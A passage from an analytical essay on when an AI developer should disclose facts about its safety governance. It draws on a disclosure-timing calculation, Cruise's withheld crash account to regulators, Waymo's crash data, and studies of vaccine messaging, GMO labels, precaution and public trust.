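A small calculation with invented numbers can add that outcome back. Suppose a developer's safety committee has never met, and the public doesn't know. The company would lose 4 units of trust if it announced this now, and 2 if it waited until the argument about AI had cooled. If somebody exposed it while the company was waiting, the company would lose 10.

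Let p be the chance of exposure during the wait. The expected cost of waiting is 10p + 2(1 − p), or 2 + 8p. This is less than 4 only if p is below 25%. In general:

limit on p = (cost now − cost later) / (cost of exposure − cost later)

If the chance of exposure is 3% a month, the chance that the problem stays secret for n months is 0.97 to the power n, which drops below 75% after about nine and a half months. If the argument takes six months to die down, the chance of exposure is about 17% and the expected cost of waiting is 3.3, so the company does better to wait. If it takes a year, the chance is about 31% and the expected cost is 4.4, so the company should announce now.

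| Change to one number | Highest chance of exposure at which waiting pays | Longest wait that pays |
|---|---|---|
| None | 25% | 9.4 months |
| Announcing now costs 3 | 12.5% | 4.4 months |
| Announcing now costs 6 | 50% | 22.8 months |
| Announcing later costs 3 | 14.3% | 5.1 months |
| Announcing later costs 4 | 0% | Never pays |
| Exposure costs 6 | 50% | 22.8 months |
| Exposure costs 20 | 11.1% | 3.9 months |
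| Exposure chance is 1% a month | 25% | 28.6 months |
| Exposure chance is 10% a month | 25% | 2.7 months |

The answer depends heavily on the monthly chance of exposure, which a company can only guess at. The names of DeepMind's ethics board members stayed out of the press for at least 45 months. If the chance of exposure were 3% a month, a secret would last that long about one time in four, so Google was either somewhat lucky or facing a lower risk.

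The damage from announcing later is the least reliable number. It is 2 only if the controversy cools and people don't hold the delay against the company. If they ask why it waited two years, and answering does as much damage as an early announcement would have, waiting never benefits the company, even with no risk of a leak.

The chance of exposure also affects how much a company loses by announcing a problem. Vaughan-Johnston and colleagues cite a 2018 study by Krylova and others, who found that people give a confession more credit when nobody else was likely to discover the wrongdoing. A company whose secret is very unlikely to come out might therefore lose only 3 by announcing now, which halves the acceptable risk to 12.5%. A company that confesses the day before a newspaper publishes will probably get much less credit.

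The calculation includes only the company's own loss, not the value of what regulators or the public could have done with the information. In Cruise's case, they could have done a lot with it.

### What Cruise told its regulators

Cruise, mostly owned by General Motors (GM), ran driverless taxis in San Francisco. Its three main regulators were the California Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV), which licensed the cars; the California Public Utilities Commission (CPUC), which licensed the passenger service; and the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal agency that collects crash reports. The DMV had already asked Cruise to halve its fleet after one of its cars collided with a fire engine that had its lights and siren on, InsideEVs reported.

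At about 9:30 pm on 2 October 2023, a human driver hit a woman on a crossing and fled. According to the California DMV's *Order of Suspension* (2023), she fell into the path of a Cruise car, which braked hard, ran over her and stopped. The car then tried to pull over with her underneath, dragging her about 20 feet at up to 7 mph. Cruise later published an engineering firm's explanation that the software had classed the collision as a side impact, after which it was programmed to pull over, and that a mapping error kept it from detecting that the car was already in the outside lane.

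Cruise also hired a law firm, Quinn Emanuel, which interviewed 88 people, reviewed more than 200,000 documents and described in unusual detail how the company decided what to say. Shortly before 1 am Cruise issued a press statement blaming the human driver, apparently before its staff realised that the car had moved again. At 3:45 am an employee pointed this out in an internal chat. By morning more than 100 employees knew about the dragging, including senior leaders, who discussed whether to correct the statement or give journalists the full video but did neither.

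| Audience | What Cruise told or showed them on 3 October | When they got the full video |
|---|---|---|
| NHTSA | A spoken summary and a written report, both without the dragging; that part of the video failed to play | The same day, though Cruise left the dragging out of its next written report too |
| DMV | By the DMV's account, a video that ended when the car first stopped | 13 October, after another agency had told the DMV about the dragging |
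| CPUC | A phone call describing only an immediate stop | 19 October |
| City police, fire and transport officials | The full video, several times, after which they asked about the dragging | 3 October |
| Journalists | A shorter clip and the uncorrected statement | Cruise did not share it |

Cruise and the DMV dispute what happened in their meeting. Quinn Emanuel concluded that Cruise's staff played or tried to play the full 45-second video for each regulator they met that day, and that a bad internet connection probably disrupted three of the showings. The staff meant to let the video "speak for itself" and expected the regulators to ask questions. Neither side disputes that nobody from Cruise told these regulators verbally that the car had dragged a woman along the street.

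Forbes reported the dragging on 6 October, four days after the crash. On 24 October the DMV suspended Cruise's permits to run cars without a driver, and within days Cruise had stopped its driverless cars across the country. On the day of the suspension, Cruise wrote in a blog post that it had "proactively shared information" with its regulators, including the full video. The California Public Utilities Commission's *Joint Assigned Commissioner's and Assigned Administrative Law Judge's Ruling* (2023) called this claim misleading because Cruise had withheld information from the commission for 15 days.

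### How much of the damage came from the withheld account

It is tempting to blame everything that followed on the cover-up, if it was one. The consequences divide up less neatly.

| Consequence | What it was for |
|---|---|
| Suspension of the driverless permits | Both: the DMV judged the cars unsafe and said Cruise had misrepresented safety information |
| $8 million settlement with the pedestrian | The crash |
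| Recall and software update, November 2023 | The crash |
| Nine departures in December 2023 | Cruise's response to the crash |
| $112,500 to the CPUC, $1.5 million to NHTSA and $500,000 in a criminal case | The withheld account |

The CPUC imposed the maximum penalty, $7,500 for each of the 15 days, according to Claims Journal (2024). SFist (2024), which also reported the $8 million settlement, complained that Cruise got off easily and that the commission had refused calls for an independent investigation. The three penalties for withholding the account total about $2.1 million. The Los Angeles Times (2023) reported that GM lost $1.9 billion on Cruise in the first nine months of 2023, which is about $7 million a day, so the fines alone equaled less than eight hours of ordinary losses.

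The permits were worth far more, but it is unclear whether Cruise would have kept them if it had described the dragging on 3 October. The DMV knew that morning that the car had hit a pedestrian and did not suspend anything, and Quinn Emanuel called the suspension a "self-inflicted wound". But Smith (2024), a law professor, points out that the firm's clients included both Cruise and GM and that its report omits GM's internal discussions. The timing doesn't settle it either, because the DMV learned of the dragging and of Cruise's omission at the same time. A car driving off with a person underneath it is a good reason to suspend a permit, however frank the company is about it. Cruise would probably have faced some restriction anyway, perhaps like the earlier cut to its fleet, but it would have avoided the accusation of misrepresentation and very likely the fines.

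The criminal case concerned Cruise's written report to NHTSA. The U.S. Attorney's Office announced in *Cruise Admits To Submitting A False Report To Influence A Federal Investigation* that the company had accepted responsibility for providing a false record with intent to impede, obstruct or influence the investigation. Ten months earlier, Quinn Emanuel had said that the evidence so far did not establish any intent to mislead regulators. Prosecutors gave Cruise credit for investigating itself and publishing the findings, and they agreed to defer prosecution. Candour therefore still brought some benefit after exposure, although a company's published account of its own conduct can be more favourable than the one it later accepts in court.

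GM stopped funding Cruise's robotaxi service in December 2024. General Motors' *GM to refocus autonomous driving development on personal vehicles* (2024) blamed the time and money needed to expand and an increasingly competitive market, and did not mention the crash. GM expected to save more than $1 billion a year. Reuters' *GM to exit loss-making Cruise robotaxi business* (2024) put GM's total investment since 2016 at more than $10 billion. Cruise was losing money before the crash, and Ford had closed its own robotaxi unit in 2022 because of the cost. The suspension surely made things worse, since it took Cruise's cars off the road while competitors kept going, but there is no good way to measure how much.

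Cruise's position looks hopeless under the break-even calculation because exposure was close to certain. Firefighters had freed the woman from under the car, city officials had watched the full video, and more than 100 employees knew. Nobody at Cruise seems to have made this calculation, though. Its leaders were preoccupied with early headlines that blamed their car for the whole accident, and they wanted the hit-and-run driver's role reported first, which was a form of waiting for a fairer hearing.

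On 3 October Cruise's safety and engineering teams asked whether to ground the fleet, but the chief executive and chief operating officer decided to keep the cars running. The DMV could have overruled them, but it did not have the full video for another ten days. It wrote in its order that the omission had hindered its ability to judge whether the cars were safe.

### Waymo's open data and its freeway ban

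Waymo, the robotaxi company owned by Google's parent Alphabet, regularly publishes crash statistics. In September 2026 it announced that its cars had been in 82% fewer injury-causing crashes than human drivers would have been over about 271 million miles, a difference of 841 crashes, according to Slashdot's *Waymo Says Its Self-Driving Cars Reduced Injury-Causing Accidents by 82%* (2026). The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, a research body funded by insurers, had done its own study that July. TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026) reports that the study found 1.28 crashes per million miles for Waymo and 4.06 for human drivers, over roughly 50 million miles. The two studies counted different kinds of crash, so their percentages aren't directly comparable, but both found that Waymo's cars crashed less often than human drivers.

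The average combines very different results across cities. ABC7 San Francisco's *Study finds lower crash rate for Waymo vehicles in San Francisco* (2026) reports that the institute found 76% fewer crashes in Phoenix and 71% fewer in Los Angeles, but only 35% fewer in San Francisco.

The DMV still acted in November 2026, after three Waymo cars drove into a construction closure on a freeway south of San Francisco and another appeared to try to get around a highway patrol traffic break. Similar incidents in May had already led to restrictions and corrective measures. From 11 November the DMV barred Waymo from the state's freeways, calling its driverless operations there an "imminent hazard to public safety", as KQED's *‘Hazard to Public Safety’* (2026) reported. Waymo then stopped freeway rides in all its markets, according to Potter's *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series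 Of Incidents*.

The DMV's stated reasons were all about how the cars drove. It did not accuse Waymo of misrepresenting anything, and the ban covers only freeways, whereas Cruise lost its whole driverless service. Openness may have helped Waymo, but the difference in harm may have helped too. Waymo says nobody was hurt, while Cruise's car had dragged a woman 20 feet.

Waymo's statistics are also a poor test of self-disclosure, because a company with low crash rates has good reason to publish them, just as the players with high numbers in the guessing game had good reason to reveal theirs. The harder test is whether a company reports embarrassing incidents as readily. Much of the public seems to have learned about the traffic break from a viral clip.

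## How openness changes trust and acceptance

The experiments on confession dealt with wrongdoing, but much of what a developer could disclose about its safety governance mixes good and bad news, such as a committee that can only advise or a safety test with an ambiguous result. Health authorities faced something similar in late 2020, when they had to describe new COVID-19 vaccines that worked but had side effects and unknowns. Some researchers called for "radical transparency" even if it put people off, while politicians had an incentive to play down the drawbacks.

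### Open and vague messages about vaccines

*Transparent communication about negative features of COVID-19 vaccines* (Petersen, Bor and colleagues, 2021) reports experiments on more than 13,000 people, half of them Danes and half Americans. The experiments were preregistered, meaning that the researchers recorded their hypotheses and methods before collecting any data. Some participants read a message that openly described a vaccine's features, which were either good or bad. Others read a vague, reassuring message.

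Openness about a vaccine's bad features made people less willing to be vaccinated but raised their trust in the health authorities. Vague reassurance did not make people more willing to be vaccinated, and it lowered their trust and increased their belief in conspiracy theories.

Aarhus University's *Why we need to talk openly about vaccine side effects* adds that open messages with neutral or positive facts increased support for the vaccines. Petersen argues there that people who hesitate because of a disclosed side effect have a reason the authorities can discuss with them, while people who read something vague suspect that someone is misleading them, which is much harder to discuss. The university also reports that vague messages lowered acceptance, but the paper's summary concludes only that they failed to raise it.

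It matters a lot whether openness raised trust or vagueness lowered it. Kerr, Freeman and colleagues (2021), in *Effect of Information about COVID-19 Vaccine Effectiveness and Side Effects*, objected that an early version of the Danish and American study had no control group, so nobody could tell which messages had moved people from where they started. A company that says nothing about its safety board is more like a control group than like an authority issuing vague reassurances. The experiment is therefore good evidence against a press release that says only that a company "takes safety seriously", but weaker evidence against silence.

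### Detailed facts that changed very little

In January 2021, Kerr and colleagues showed 2,097 British adults one of four texts, or no text as a control. One text was a table of trial results that stated the side effects plainly, including that 90% of vaccinated people under 65 had pain at the injection site, compared with 19% of those who got a placebo. A second covered the same trial more loosely, in questions and answers. The other two explained how regulators had approved the vaccines so quickly and how vaccines work. None of the texts contained an appeal to get vaccinated.

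In the control group, who read nothing, 86.9% said they would accept a vaccine. In the other groups, between 82.9% and 87.6% did, and the differences could easily be due to chance. People who read the table took in some of it, since they estimated the rate of mild side effects at about 27%, compared with 18% in the control group, but they were no more worried about them. People who read the table or the questions and answers felt about 0.3 points better informed on a five-point scale. In a second experiment, with 2,217 people, messages that stressed how much was still uncertain about the vaccines did not reduce willingness to accept one either.

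The two teams' results conflict less than they seem to. The British texts described a real vaccine that was about 95% effective, and most of their readers had already made up their minds, so there was little bad news and it was unlikely to change many decisions. Kerr and colleagues' null result is about vaccine acceptance. They also asked how trustworthy the texts were, which is different from asking how much people trust the health authorities.

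The trade-off appeared again when the Cambridge group rewrote official persuasive texts to include drawbacks, uncertainties and the quality of the evidence. In *Transparent communication of evidence does not undermine public trust in evidence* (Kerr, Schneider and colleagues, 2022), readers rated the balanced text about a new nuclear power plant as more trustworthy than the persuasive one, but readers of the persuasive text were more supportive of nuclear power. In the parallel experiment on vaccines, the two versions did equally well in both trust and support.

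The average result for vaccines combined different reactions from believers and doubters. People who initially doubted the vaccines rated the balanced text and its producers as more trustworthy, and they reported less anger and fewer mental counterarguments. The most enthusiastic 14% slightly preferred the persuasive text. A developer that writes for its admirers will therefore get a misleading impression of how everyone else receives its announcements. This fits Lee's finding that a company's confession stops helping once people notice that it is trying to sell them something.

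An organisation can sometimes recover part of the lost acceptance without hiding anything. *Effects of side-effect risk framing strategies on COVID-19 vaccine intentions* reports a trial with 8,998 people in the United States and Britain, all of whom could see the rate of side effects. Adding the words "very low risk" next to the rate raised willingness to be vaccinated by 3.0 percentage points, comparing the risk with that of dying in a motor accident raised it by 2.4 points, and the two effects were additive. The "very low risk" label was accurate because somebody had counted the side effects. Nobody has a comparable count for the dangers of a new AI system, so a developer that called its risk "very low" would be asking people to take its word for it.

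### Admitting uncertainty before the facts change

A developer that describes its safeguards today may have to correct the description next year. In *Negative consequences of failing to communicate uncertainties during a pandemic*, Batteux, Bilovich and colleagues (2022) tested what happens when an official's claim needs a similar correction. In November 2020 they asked 328 people in Britain to imagine a government representative announcing a vaccine. Half read that it was 60% effective and had a "very good chance" of working for them. The rest read that it was between 50% and 70% effective, with an explanation of why the official couldn't be more precise. Everyone then imagined looking up the latest research a week later and finding that the true figure was nearer 40%.

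Before the correction, both groups trusted the official equally and were equally willing to be vaccinated, so admitting uncertainty had reduced neither. After the correction, trust fell in both groups, but it fell further among people who had heard the confident version. The gap in trust was about a third of a standard deviation (a measure of how much individuals typically differ), which researchers usually regard as small to moderate. Willingness to be vaccinated also fell more among people who had heard the confident version, but the difference between the groups afterward was small enough to be due to chance.

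The cautious official was also wrong, because their range did not include 40%, but people held the error against this official less. The sample was small and 71% female, and participants only imagined the week's delay.

Stedtnitz and colleagues ran a larger test of the same idea in December 2020, with 2,165 people. Giving a range for a hypothetical vaccine's safety and effectiveness did not undermine people's belief in the statistics or their willingness to take the vaccine. When the outcome was worse than expected but still inside the range, the earlier warning partly protected their confidence in the vaccine. This is probably the best argument in the vaccine research for publishing unfinished safety rules and saying that they are unfinished.

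Expressing doubt can also reduce trust. In November 2025 the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) stopped treating the lack of a link between vaccines and autism as settled and began to stress that a link could not be ruled out. A study led from the University of Vienna tested the effect of this wording on nearly 3,000 people in the United States, according to BNITM, a German institute for tropical medicine. Participants who read the text emphasising uncertainty trusted the health authority behind it less and were more likely to accept conspiracy theories (University of Copenhagen, 2026).

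The scientific consensus is that no such link exists, so the CDC's text described the evidence less accurately than the previous version had. The uncertainty in the British experiments was real. A developer can mislead people by exaggerating doubt as well as by hiding it, for example by describing a well-understood flaw as an open research question.

### Labels on modified food in Vermont

Short texts in online surveys are very different from companies' actual disclosures, such as the labels Vermont required on genetically engineered food. The state passed its labelling law in 2014, requiring wording such as "partially produced with genetic engineering". The law took effect on 1 July 2016, and a federal law overrode it 27 days later, though labelled packages stayed on the shelves for months. Many scientific organisations had opposed such labels, partly because shoppers might take them as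 a warning.

*Mandatory labels can improve attitudes toward genetically engineered food* (Kolodinsky and Lusk, 2018) found that opposition in Vermont fell by 19% relative to the rest of the country. The study combined 7,871 responses from five rounds of surveys between 2014 and 2017. The Vermont and national surveys used different methods and questions. Kolodinsky's interviewers telephoned Vermonters and asked whether they supported or opposed genetically modified ingredients in the food supply, while Lusk's national survey asked people online how concerned they were about modified food as a health hazard.

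That rules out comparing the levels directly, but not the changes. If the gap between Vermont and everywhere else narrows once labels appear, and nothing else happened to Vermont alone, then the labels are the likely reason. Economists call this a difference-in-differences estimate. On a scale from 1 to 5, where 5 means most opposed or most concerned, the average scores were:

| Survey | Vermont | Rest of the US | Gap |
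|---|---|---|---|
| March 2014 | 3.74 | 3.19 | 0.55 |
| March 2015 | 3.78 | 3.34 | 0.44 |
| March 2016 | 4.01 | 3.16 | 0.85 |
| November 2016 (after labels) | 3.47 | 3.36 | 0.11 |
| March 2017 (after labels) | 3.72 | 3.19 | 0.53 |

Across all the responses, the gap narrowed from 0.63 before the labels to 0.34 afterwards, a fall of 0.28 points, or about 7% of the score Vermont would otherwise have had. The 19% comes from a version of the model that allows Vermont and the rest of the country to follow different trends. Opposition in Vermont had been rising, so this version assumes that it would have kept rising without the labels, and estimates that they reduced it by 0.59 points. Kolodinsky and Lusk divided this by the score after labelling, 3.077. Purdue University's *Labeling decreases opposition to genetically engineered food* gives the score that the model expected without labels, 3.671,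 and the fall is 16% of that.

The pattern in the table is a bigger problem than the size of the percentage. Nearly all of the effect comes from an unusually high score in March 2016 and an unusually low one that November. By March 2017 the gap had returned to its 2014 level. Perhaps the labels reassured people and the effect wore off as labelled packages disappeared, or perhaps opposition had peaked as the law approached and would have dropped anyway. Two surveys after the law took effect, covering one state, aren't enough to tell which explanation is right.

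The result is still decent evidence against the prediction that labels would frighten people. In *GMO labels*, a blog post on the study, Lusk recalled that he had himself expected labels to raise concern, and that earlier survey experiments he ran with Marco Costanigro had found little effect in either direction. He also warned that Vermonters had become less opposed to modified food but not supportive of it.

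Kolodinsky and Lusk suggest that labels give shoppers a sense of control, which other research has linked to seeing less risk. Lusk also wondered whether people saw the label on brands they already liked and concluded that the ingredients must be all right. The study tested neither idea. Vermonters were no more likely to report seeing or looking for information about genetic engineering after labelling than before, which casts some doubt on any explanation that depends on people noticing the labels.

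If the control explanation is right, it doesn't transfer well to AI governance. A shopper who reads a label can put the packet back, but someone who reads that a developer's safety committee is only advisory can do little beyond choosing another chatbot. Vermont's labels were also compulsory, so no single company stood out by admitting something. But the state introduced them during a national argument, in a year when legislators in 25 states proposed 70 bills on the subject, and the argument did not get worse in Vermont. The law there came without a ballot campaign, so Vermonters did not see the advertising that one would have brought.

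### Precautions that make people worry

Announcing a safeguard can also alert people to a danger they had not considered. Lin and Selinger reacted much this way to DeepMind's ethics board in 2014, and there is some experimental evidence that the reaction is common.

Wiedemann and Schütz (2005), in *The Precautionary Principle and Risk Perception*, gave 246 students and employees of the University of Innsbruck a short text about radiation from mobile phone masts. It mentioned the public debate and reported that an international commission considered the existing limits adequate. Some participants read only this. The others also read about a precaution: keeping exposure as low as possible, keeping masts away from schools and hospitals, or Switzerland's limits, which were ten times stricter.

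People who read about a precaution felt more threatened, and the type of precaution made little difference. In a second experiment, 84 people read the basic text with or without a sentence saying that local authorities wanted residents to have a say in where masts went. Those who read the extra sentence had less trust that the authorities were protecting public health, although participation is a standard recommendation for winning trust. One possible reason is that the sentence implied that residents had no say at the time.

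Wiedemann and Schütz conceded that critics might call the effects small, and their participants were mostly young people at one university. Adding a sentence that stressed scientific uncertainty made no difference to any of the answers, so the precaution itself seems to have worried people, rather than the uncertainty used to justify it.

A much larger study points the other way. Eggeling-Böcker, Karabetsos and colleagues (2026), in *RF-EMF Risk Perception and Trust in Radiation Protection Authorities*, surveyed 2,169 people in Germany and Greece in the spring of 2024. Some read basic information about radiation from mobile phones, and others also read simple advice on reducing their exposure. The advice did not make people more worried or reduce their trust in the authorities. It raised only their estimate of the risk to someone who takes no precautions, which is arguably what such advice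 implies. A third group read an additional explanation of what "precaution" means and how it differs from preventing a known harm. The explanation was meant to calm people, but those who read it saw more risk than those who had read only the basic text.

The newer study is better, but it covers precautions people can take themselves, such as using a headset, and its advice made participants feel more able to protect themselves. Wiedemann and Schütz studied precautions that institutions take, and Eggeling-Böcker and colleagues note that such studies have often found increased concern. A safety board or a rule for halting a model's release is an institutional precaution, so the worry about alarming people still applies to AI companies, though the effect is probably modest.

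A related argument is that reassurance nobody asked for makes people suspicious. In *Fresh takes on five health data sharing domains*, Guerrini, Majumder and colleagues (2023) interviewed 24 experts on sharing medical data. One advised against talking about privacy too much, comparing it to a café telling customers that its coffee contains no poison, which would make customers who had never thought about poison start to wonder. This is only one interviewee's opinion, and Guerrini and colleagues note that groups differ in how concerned they are to begin with.

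The café comparison works only if the subject hasn't already occurred to people. When newspapers regularly describe a company's product as a possible danger to humanity, its customers have already thought about the danger. The café's problem is more likely to affect a developer that announces safeguards against a specific hazard most of its users had never heard of.

### What people predict about their own trust

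When asked directly, people usually say that openness would increase their trust. In *Operationalizing transparency regarding the use of health data for research*, Cumyn, Ménard and colleagues (2026) report a telephone survey of 366 adults in Quebec, where researchers may use medical records without telling the patients. Of the respondents, 76% said that access to information about this practice would increase their trust in how researchers use the data. More than 90% thought it was important for Quebec to set up ways of informing people within five years.

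Respondents who say that more information would increase their trust are predicting their own reaction without knowing what the information would contain. Saying yes is also easy, because it commits them to nothing and makes them sound reasonable. The Danes and Americans who read about a vaccine's actual drawbacks trusted the authorities more, as such respondents would predict, but they were also less willing to be vaccinated.

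In the Quebec survey, more than half of respondents didn't know that researchers might be using their records. The interviewers then told everyone that this could happen, even without their knowledge or consent. They asked about trust in researchers only afterwards, so nobody can tell whether this disclosure changed it. At that point, 83% had high or very high trust in university researchers, but only 42% did in private companies based outside Quebec. A foreign AI company should not assume that the results of openness by a health service apply to it.

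People's accounts of why they lost trust have a similar weakness. *The impact of nontransparent health communication during the COVID-19 pandemic* reports on 763 people who were hesitant about COVID-19 vaccines. Almost 35% said that communication from scientists and politicians had made them more sceptical about vaccines in general, and of these about 61% felt that key information was missing. Some may be right about the cause, but others may already have been sceptical and found it convenient to blame the official messages. We can't distinguish these groups using a survey taken afterwards.

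An experiment on AI developers would need to avoid the same problem. It would tell participants a specific fact, such as that a company's safety committee can delay a release but not stop it, and vary whether the company announced this at launch, announced it a year later or admitted it after a leak. A control group that wasn't told the fact would provide a baseline. Experiments that tell people a picture or article was made by AI don't test this, because participants are judging the work, not the company's conduct.

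None of the vaccine or mobile phone experiments varied when the organisation spoke. They also measured opinions within minutes of participants reading the material, although *Uncertainty communication, trust and health promotion* urges researchers to study the long-term effects of admitting uncertainty as well as the immediate ones. Petersen's case for openness depends on long-term effects, since he expects the trust it builds to help with the next vaccination or health crisis.

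## Whether controversy cools with time

Most of those experiments lasted minutes, while a company that waits for calm is counting on attitudes changing over years. It expects newspapers and voters to lose interest in AI, and people who distrust the industry today to give it a fairer hearing later. Public interest in most issues does fade, but there is much less reason to think that distrust fades with it.

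### Losing interest without changing one's mind

Anthony Downs, an American economist, described how interest fades in a 1972 essay on environmental politics. He called the pattern the issue-attention cycle and gave it five stages:

1. A problem worries specialists, but most people haven't noticed it.
2. A dramatic event alarms the public, and many people feel confident that society can fix the problem.
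3. People realise what a solution would cost, and that some of them benefit from the problem.
4. Interest declines as people grow discouraged or bored, or prefer not to think about it. By now another issue has usually caught their attention.
5. The issue gets little attention for a long time, apart from occasional revivals.

The issue-attention cycle describes how much people think about a problem and doesn't imply that they come to agree about it. *The Issue-Attention Cycle*, a blog post by the research firm ARRC, suggests that climate change has already been through all five stages, yet people still disagree bitterly about it. People who get bored with an argument usually keep the opinions they formed during it, and the next scandal can restart the argument.

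Downs also pointed out that the agencies and laws governments create while the public is alarmed tend to outlast the alarm. A company that says nothing while the public is alarmed may end up under rules that officials wrote without its evidence.

He did not expect every issue to follow the cycle. He thought it likely for problems that hurt only a minority, came from arrangements benefiting many people or a powerful few, and weren't exciting enough to hold an audience. AI fits the last condition poorly because developers keep releasing new models, and each release can restart the argument.

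### Is trust easier to lose than to gain?

The best-known reason to doubt that distrust fades is the asymmetry principle of Paul Slovic, a psychologist who studies how people judge risks. In *Perceived risk, trust, and democracy* (1993), he argued that an institution builds trust slowly and can lose it through a single mistake. He and three colleagues had shown people 45 statements about the management of a nuclear power plant and asked how much each would raise or lower their trust in the managers. Some statements were good news (the plant kept good records) and others were bad (inspectors had found its record keeping poor).

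In *A Psychological Approach to Understanding how Trust is Built and Lost*, Eiser and White (2006) re-examined the answers, which came from 103 people. On a scale that ran to 7 in either direction, bad news lowered trust by an average of 4.73 points and good news raised it by 3.07.

Among the individual statements, falsified records did the most damage, with a cover-up and a lie to the government also among the worst. Learning that there was no evidence of the plant withholding information did very little good, not much more than learning that it gave money to local charities. The most effective good news was that a local board had the authority to close the plant, and a local board that could only advise ranked a little lower. These people, at least, cared about the powers of an oversight body, which Suleyman wouldn't describe in 2015.

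Slovic's explanation was that bad events are specific and easy to notice, while good ones are vague. News outlets report a plant's accidents but not its days of safe operation. People who already distrust an institution may also avoid contact with it, and so never learn anything that might change their minds.

Eiser and White doubted that this was the whole story, since trust would have died out long ago if people abandoned every institution after one mistake. If it were, a distrusted industry would have little hope of recovering, by waiting or by any other means. They suspected that the choice of a nuclear plant had skewed the result. Many people already disliked nuclear power, so the bad news was also what they expected.

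To test this, White and Eiser described six good and six bad events to participants and told them that the events had happened in either the nuclear industry or the pharmaceutical industry, which people viewed less negatively. Bad news again had the larger effect for nuclear power, but for pharmaceuticals, good news raised trust more than bad news lowered it. Good news also outweighed bad news about food additives when the additive was a vitamin.

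Poortinga and Pidgeon (2004), in *Trust, the Asymmetry Principle, and the Role of Prior Beliefs*, asked 396 people in Britain about genetically modified food. Overall, bad news had more effect than good news, as Slovic would have predicted. But people with clear views for or against modified food interpreted the events to fit those views, and only people in the middle gave more weight to bad news. Surveys about nuclear power and the food supply in *New Information and Social Trust* (2002) likewise showed that both the type of news and people's earlier trust mattered.

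Even a disaster may not change people's opinions much. Eiser happened to send out a survey about nuclear power shortly before the Chernobyl accident in 1986, and he and his colleagues contacted the same people again afterwards. Opinion had shifted only modestly against nuclear power, and people's earlier attitudes still strongly predicted their later ones.

A single piece of bad news probably won't ruin an AI company that people already like. A company facing a hostile public can't expect much from time alone, because hostile people will discount its good news whenever it comes. Undecided people are the easiest to win over, but bad news also affects them most. If a company says nothing while critics publish, undecided people will hear mostly bad news.

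Eiser and White also compared news about single events with news about standing policies. They sorted Slovic's statements into the two types and then ran a smaller study of their own. The figures show how much good news of each type raised trust and how much bad news lowered it.

| News about | Good (Slovic's data) | Bad (Slovic's data) | Good (new study) | Bad (new study) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
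| A single event | 2.50 | 5.10 | 0.83 | 1.55 |
| A standing policy | 3.64 | 4.35 | 1.69 | 1.68 |

The two studies used different scales, so effects can be compared only within each study. In both, a good policy raised trust more than a good event did, and in the new study a good policy affected trust as much as a bad one did. By analogy, a developer would gain more trust by announcing a rule that it must test every model before release than by announcing that one model passed. It can also announce a rule before it has a success to report. But the participants took each policy as fact, whereas readers of a real company's announcement may doubt that it will follow the rule.

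### Nanotechnology, before anyone had taken sides

Existing opinions strongly influence how people read news, which is an obvious reason to speak before those opinions form. Dan Kahan, a law professor at Yale, and his colleagues tried to observe that early stage by studying public opinion of nanotechnology, the engineering of materials at the scale of atoms and molecules. In 2006 most Americans knew almost nothing about it.

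In December of that year, Kahan, Slovic and colleagues surveyed about 1,850 American adults online for *Affect, Values, and Nanotechnology Risk Perceptions* (the published article, *Cultural cognition of the risks and benefits of nanotechnology*, 2008, reports 1,862). Roughly 1,500 read only a two-sentence definition of nanotechnology. The other 350 or so also read, in random order, one paragraph on possible benefits, such as better medical treatments and stain-resistant clothing, and one on possible risks, such as harm from breathing in tiny particles. Everyone then judged whether the benefits or the risks would be greater, on a scale from 1 (risks much greater) to 4 (benefits much greater).

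The researchers had also used two sets of questions to measure people's values. One separated hierarchists, who favour clear social ranks, from egalitarians. The other separated individualists, who think people should look after themselves, from communitarians, who think society should look after its members. Earlier research had found that egalitarians and communitarians tend to worry more about industrial and environmental hazards.

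| Group | Definition only | Definition plus benefits and risks |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone | 2.66 | 2.65 |
| Individualists | 2.62 | 2.73 |
| Communitarians | 2.70 | 2.54 |
| Hierarchists | 2.64 | 2.72 |
| Egalitarians | 2.67 | 2.58 |
| Conservatives | 2.66 | 2.71 |
| Liberals | 2.78 | 2.62 |

On average, the information did not change people's opinions of nanotechnology, because shifts in opposite directions cancelled out. People with different values gave nearly the same answers after reading only the definition, but disagreed after reading identical paragraphs. Before the study, researchers had noticed that people who knew more about nanotechnology liked it better, and some expected support to grow as awareness spread. Kahan and colleagues found no sign of this. They concluded that people already inclined to like nanotechnology had probably chosen to read about it.

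The split was small, however. The largest change in the table is 0.16 on a scale that spans three points, and the shift between hierarchists and egalitarians was only borderline statistically significant. Kahan and colleagues expected a wider split outside the laboratory, where people choose their own news. John Gastil, one of the team, predicted in a release from the Nanotechnology Project that attitudes might divide as they had over nuclear power and climate change.

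Nanotechnology was not widely known enough for controversy over it to have cooled. The European Commission's *Europeans and Biotechnology in 2010*, a survey of 30,800 people in 32 countries, found that only 45% of people in the European Union had heard of it. Six in ten of those with an opinion supported its use in consumer products.

In the experiment, nearly nine in ten of the people who read only the definition already had a view on whether the benefits or risks were greater, based largely on a gut reaction. A company that keeps quiet leaves them with that reaction until somebody else explains the subject. But the experiment doesn't show that speaking early prevents division, because balanced and accurate information was enough to divide people. It also gave people an argument about whether a technology is dangerous, whereas a developer can explain who has the power to stop a release without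 claiming that AI is good for the world.

Who does the explaining also seems to matter. *Toward a Comprehensive Strategy for Nanotechnology Risk Communication* (Kahan and Rejeski, 2009) summarises a second experiment, in which people read the arguments as the views of invented policy experts. They tended to agree with whichever expert seemed to share their values, whatever position that expert took. When people saw experts with values like their own on both sides of the debate, their opinions moved closer together.

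This supports appointing people with a wide range of outlooks to a safety board. Google's ATEAC had some of that range, with the president of the Heritage Foundation serving alongside academics, but it lasted nine days. The invented experts had no past statements for anyone to object to.

A third experiment gives developers reason to be wary of promising that AI will protect people from other dangers. Texts that presented nanotechnology as a defence against alarming hazards, such as arsenic in drinking water or biological weapons, made people think nanotechnology was riskier. Kahan and Rejeski said they could not yet predict which descriptions would calm people, and they wanted trials with real scientists and real data.

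### Modified food in Britain and Europe

Genetically modified food, unlike nanotechnology, became controversial enough to show whether public controversy cools with time. Surveys in Britain and the rest of Europe tracked opinion on it for well over a decade.

In February 1996 the supermarkets Sainsbury's and Safeway began selling a tomato purée from the British company Zeneca. It was labelled as made from genetically modified tomatoes, cost less than ordinary purée, and sold well. Later that year Europe received the first American harvest of soya engineered to survive Monsanto's weedkiller. This soya arrived mixed with ordinary soya, and food companies put soya in a large share of processed foods, so shoppers could not tell which products contained the modified kind.

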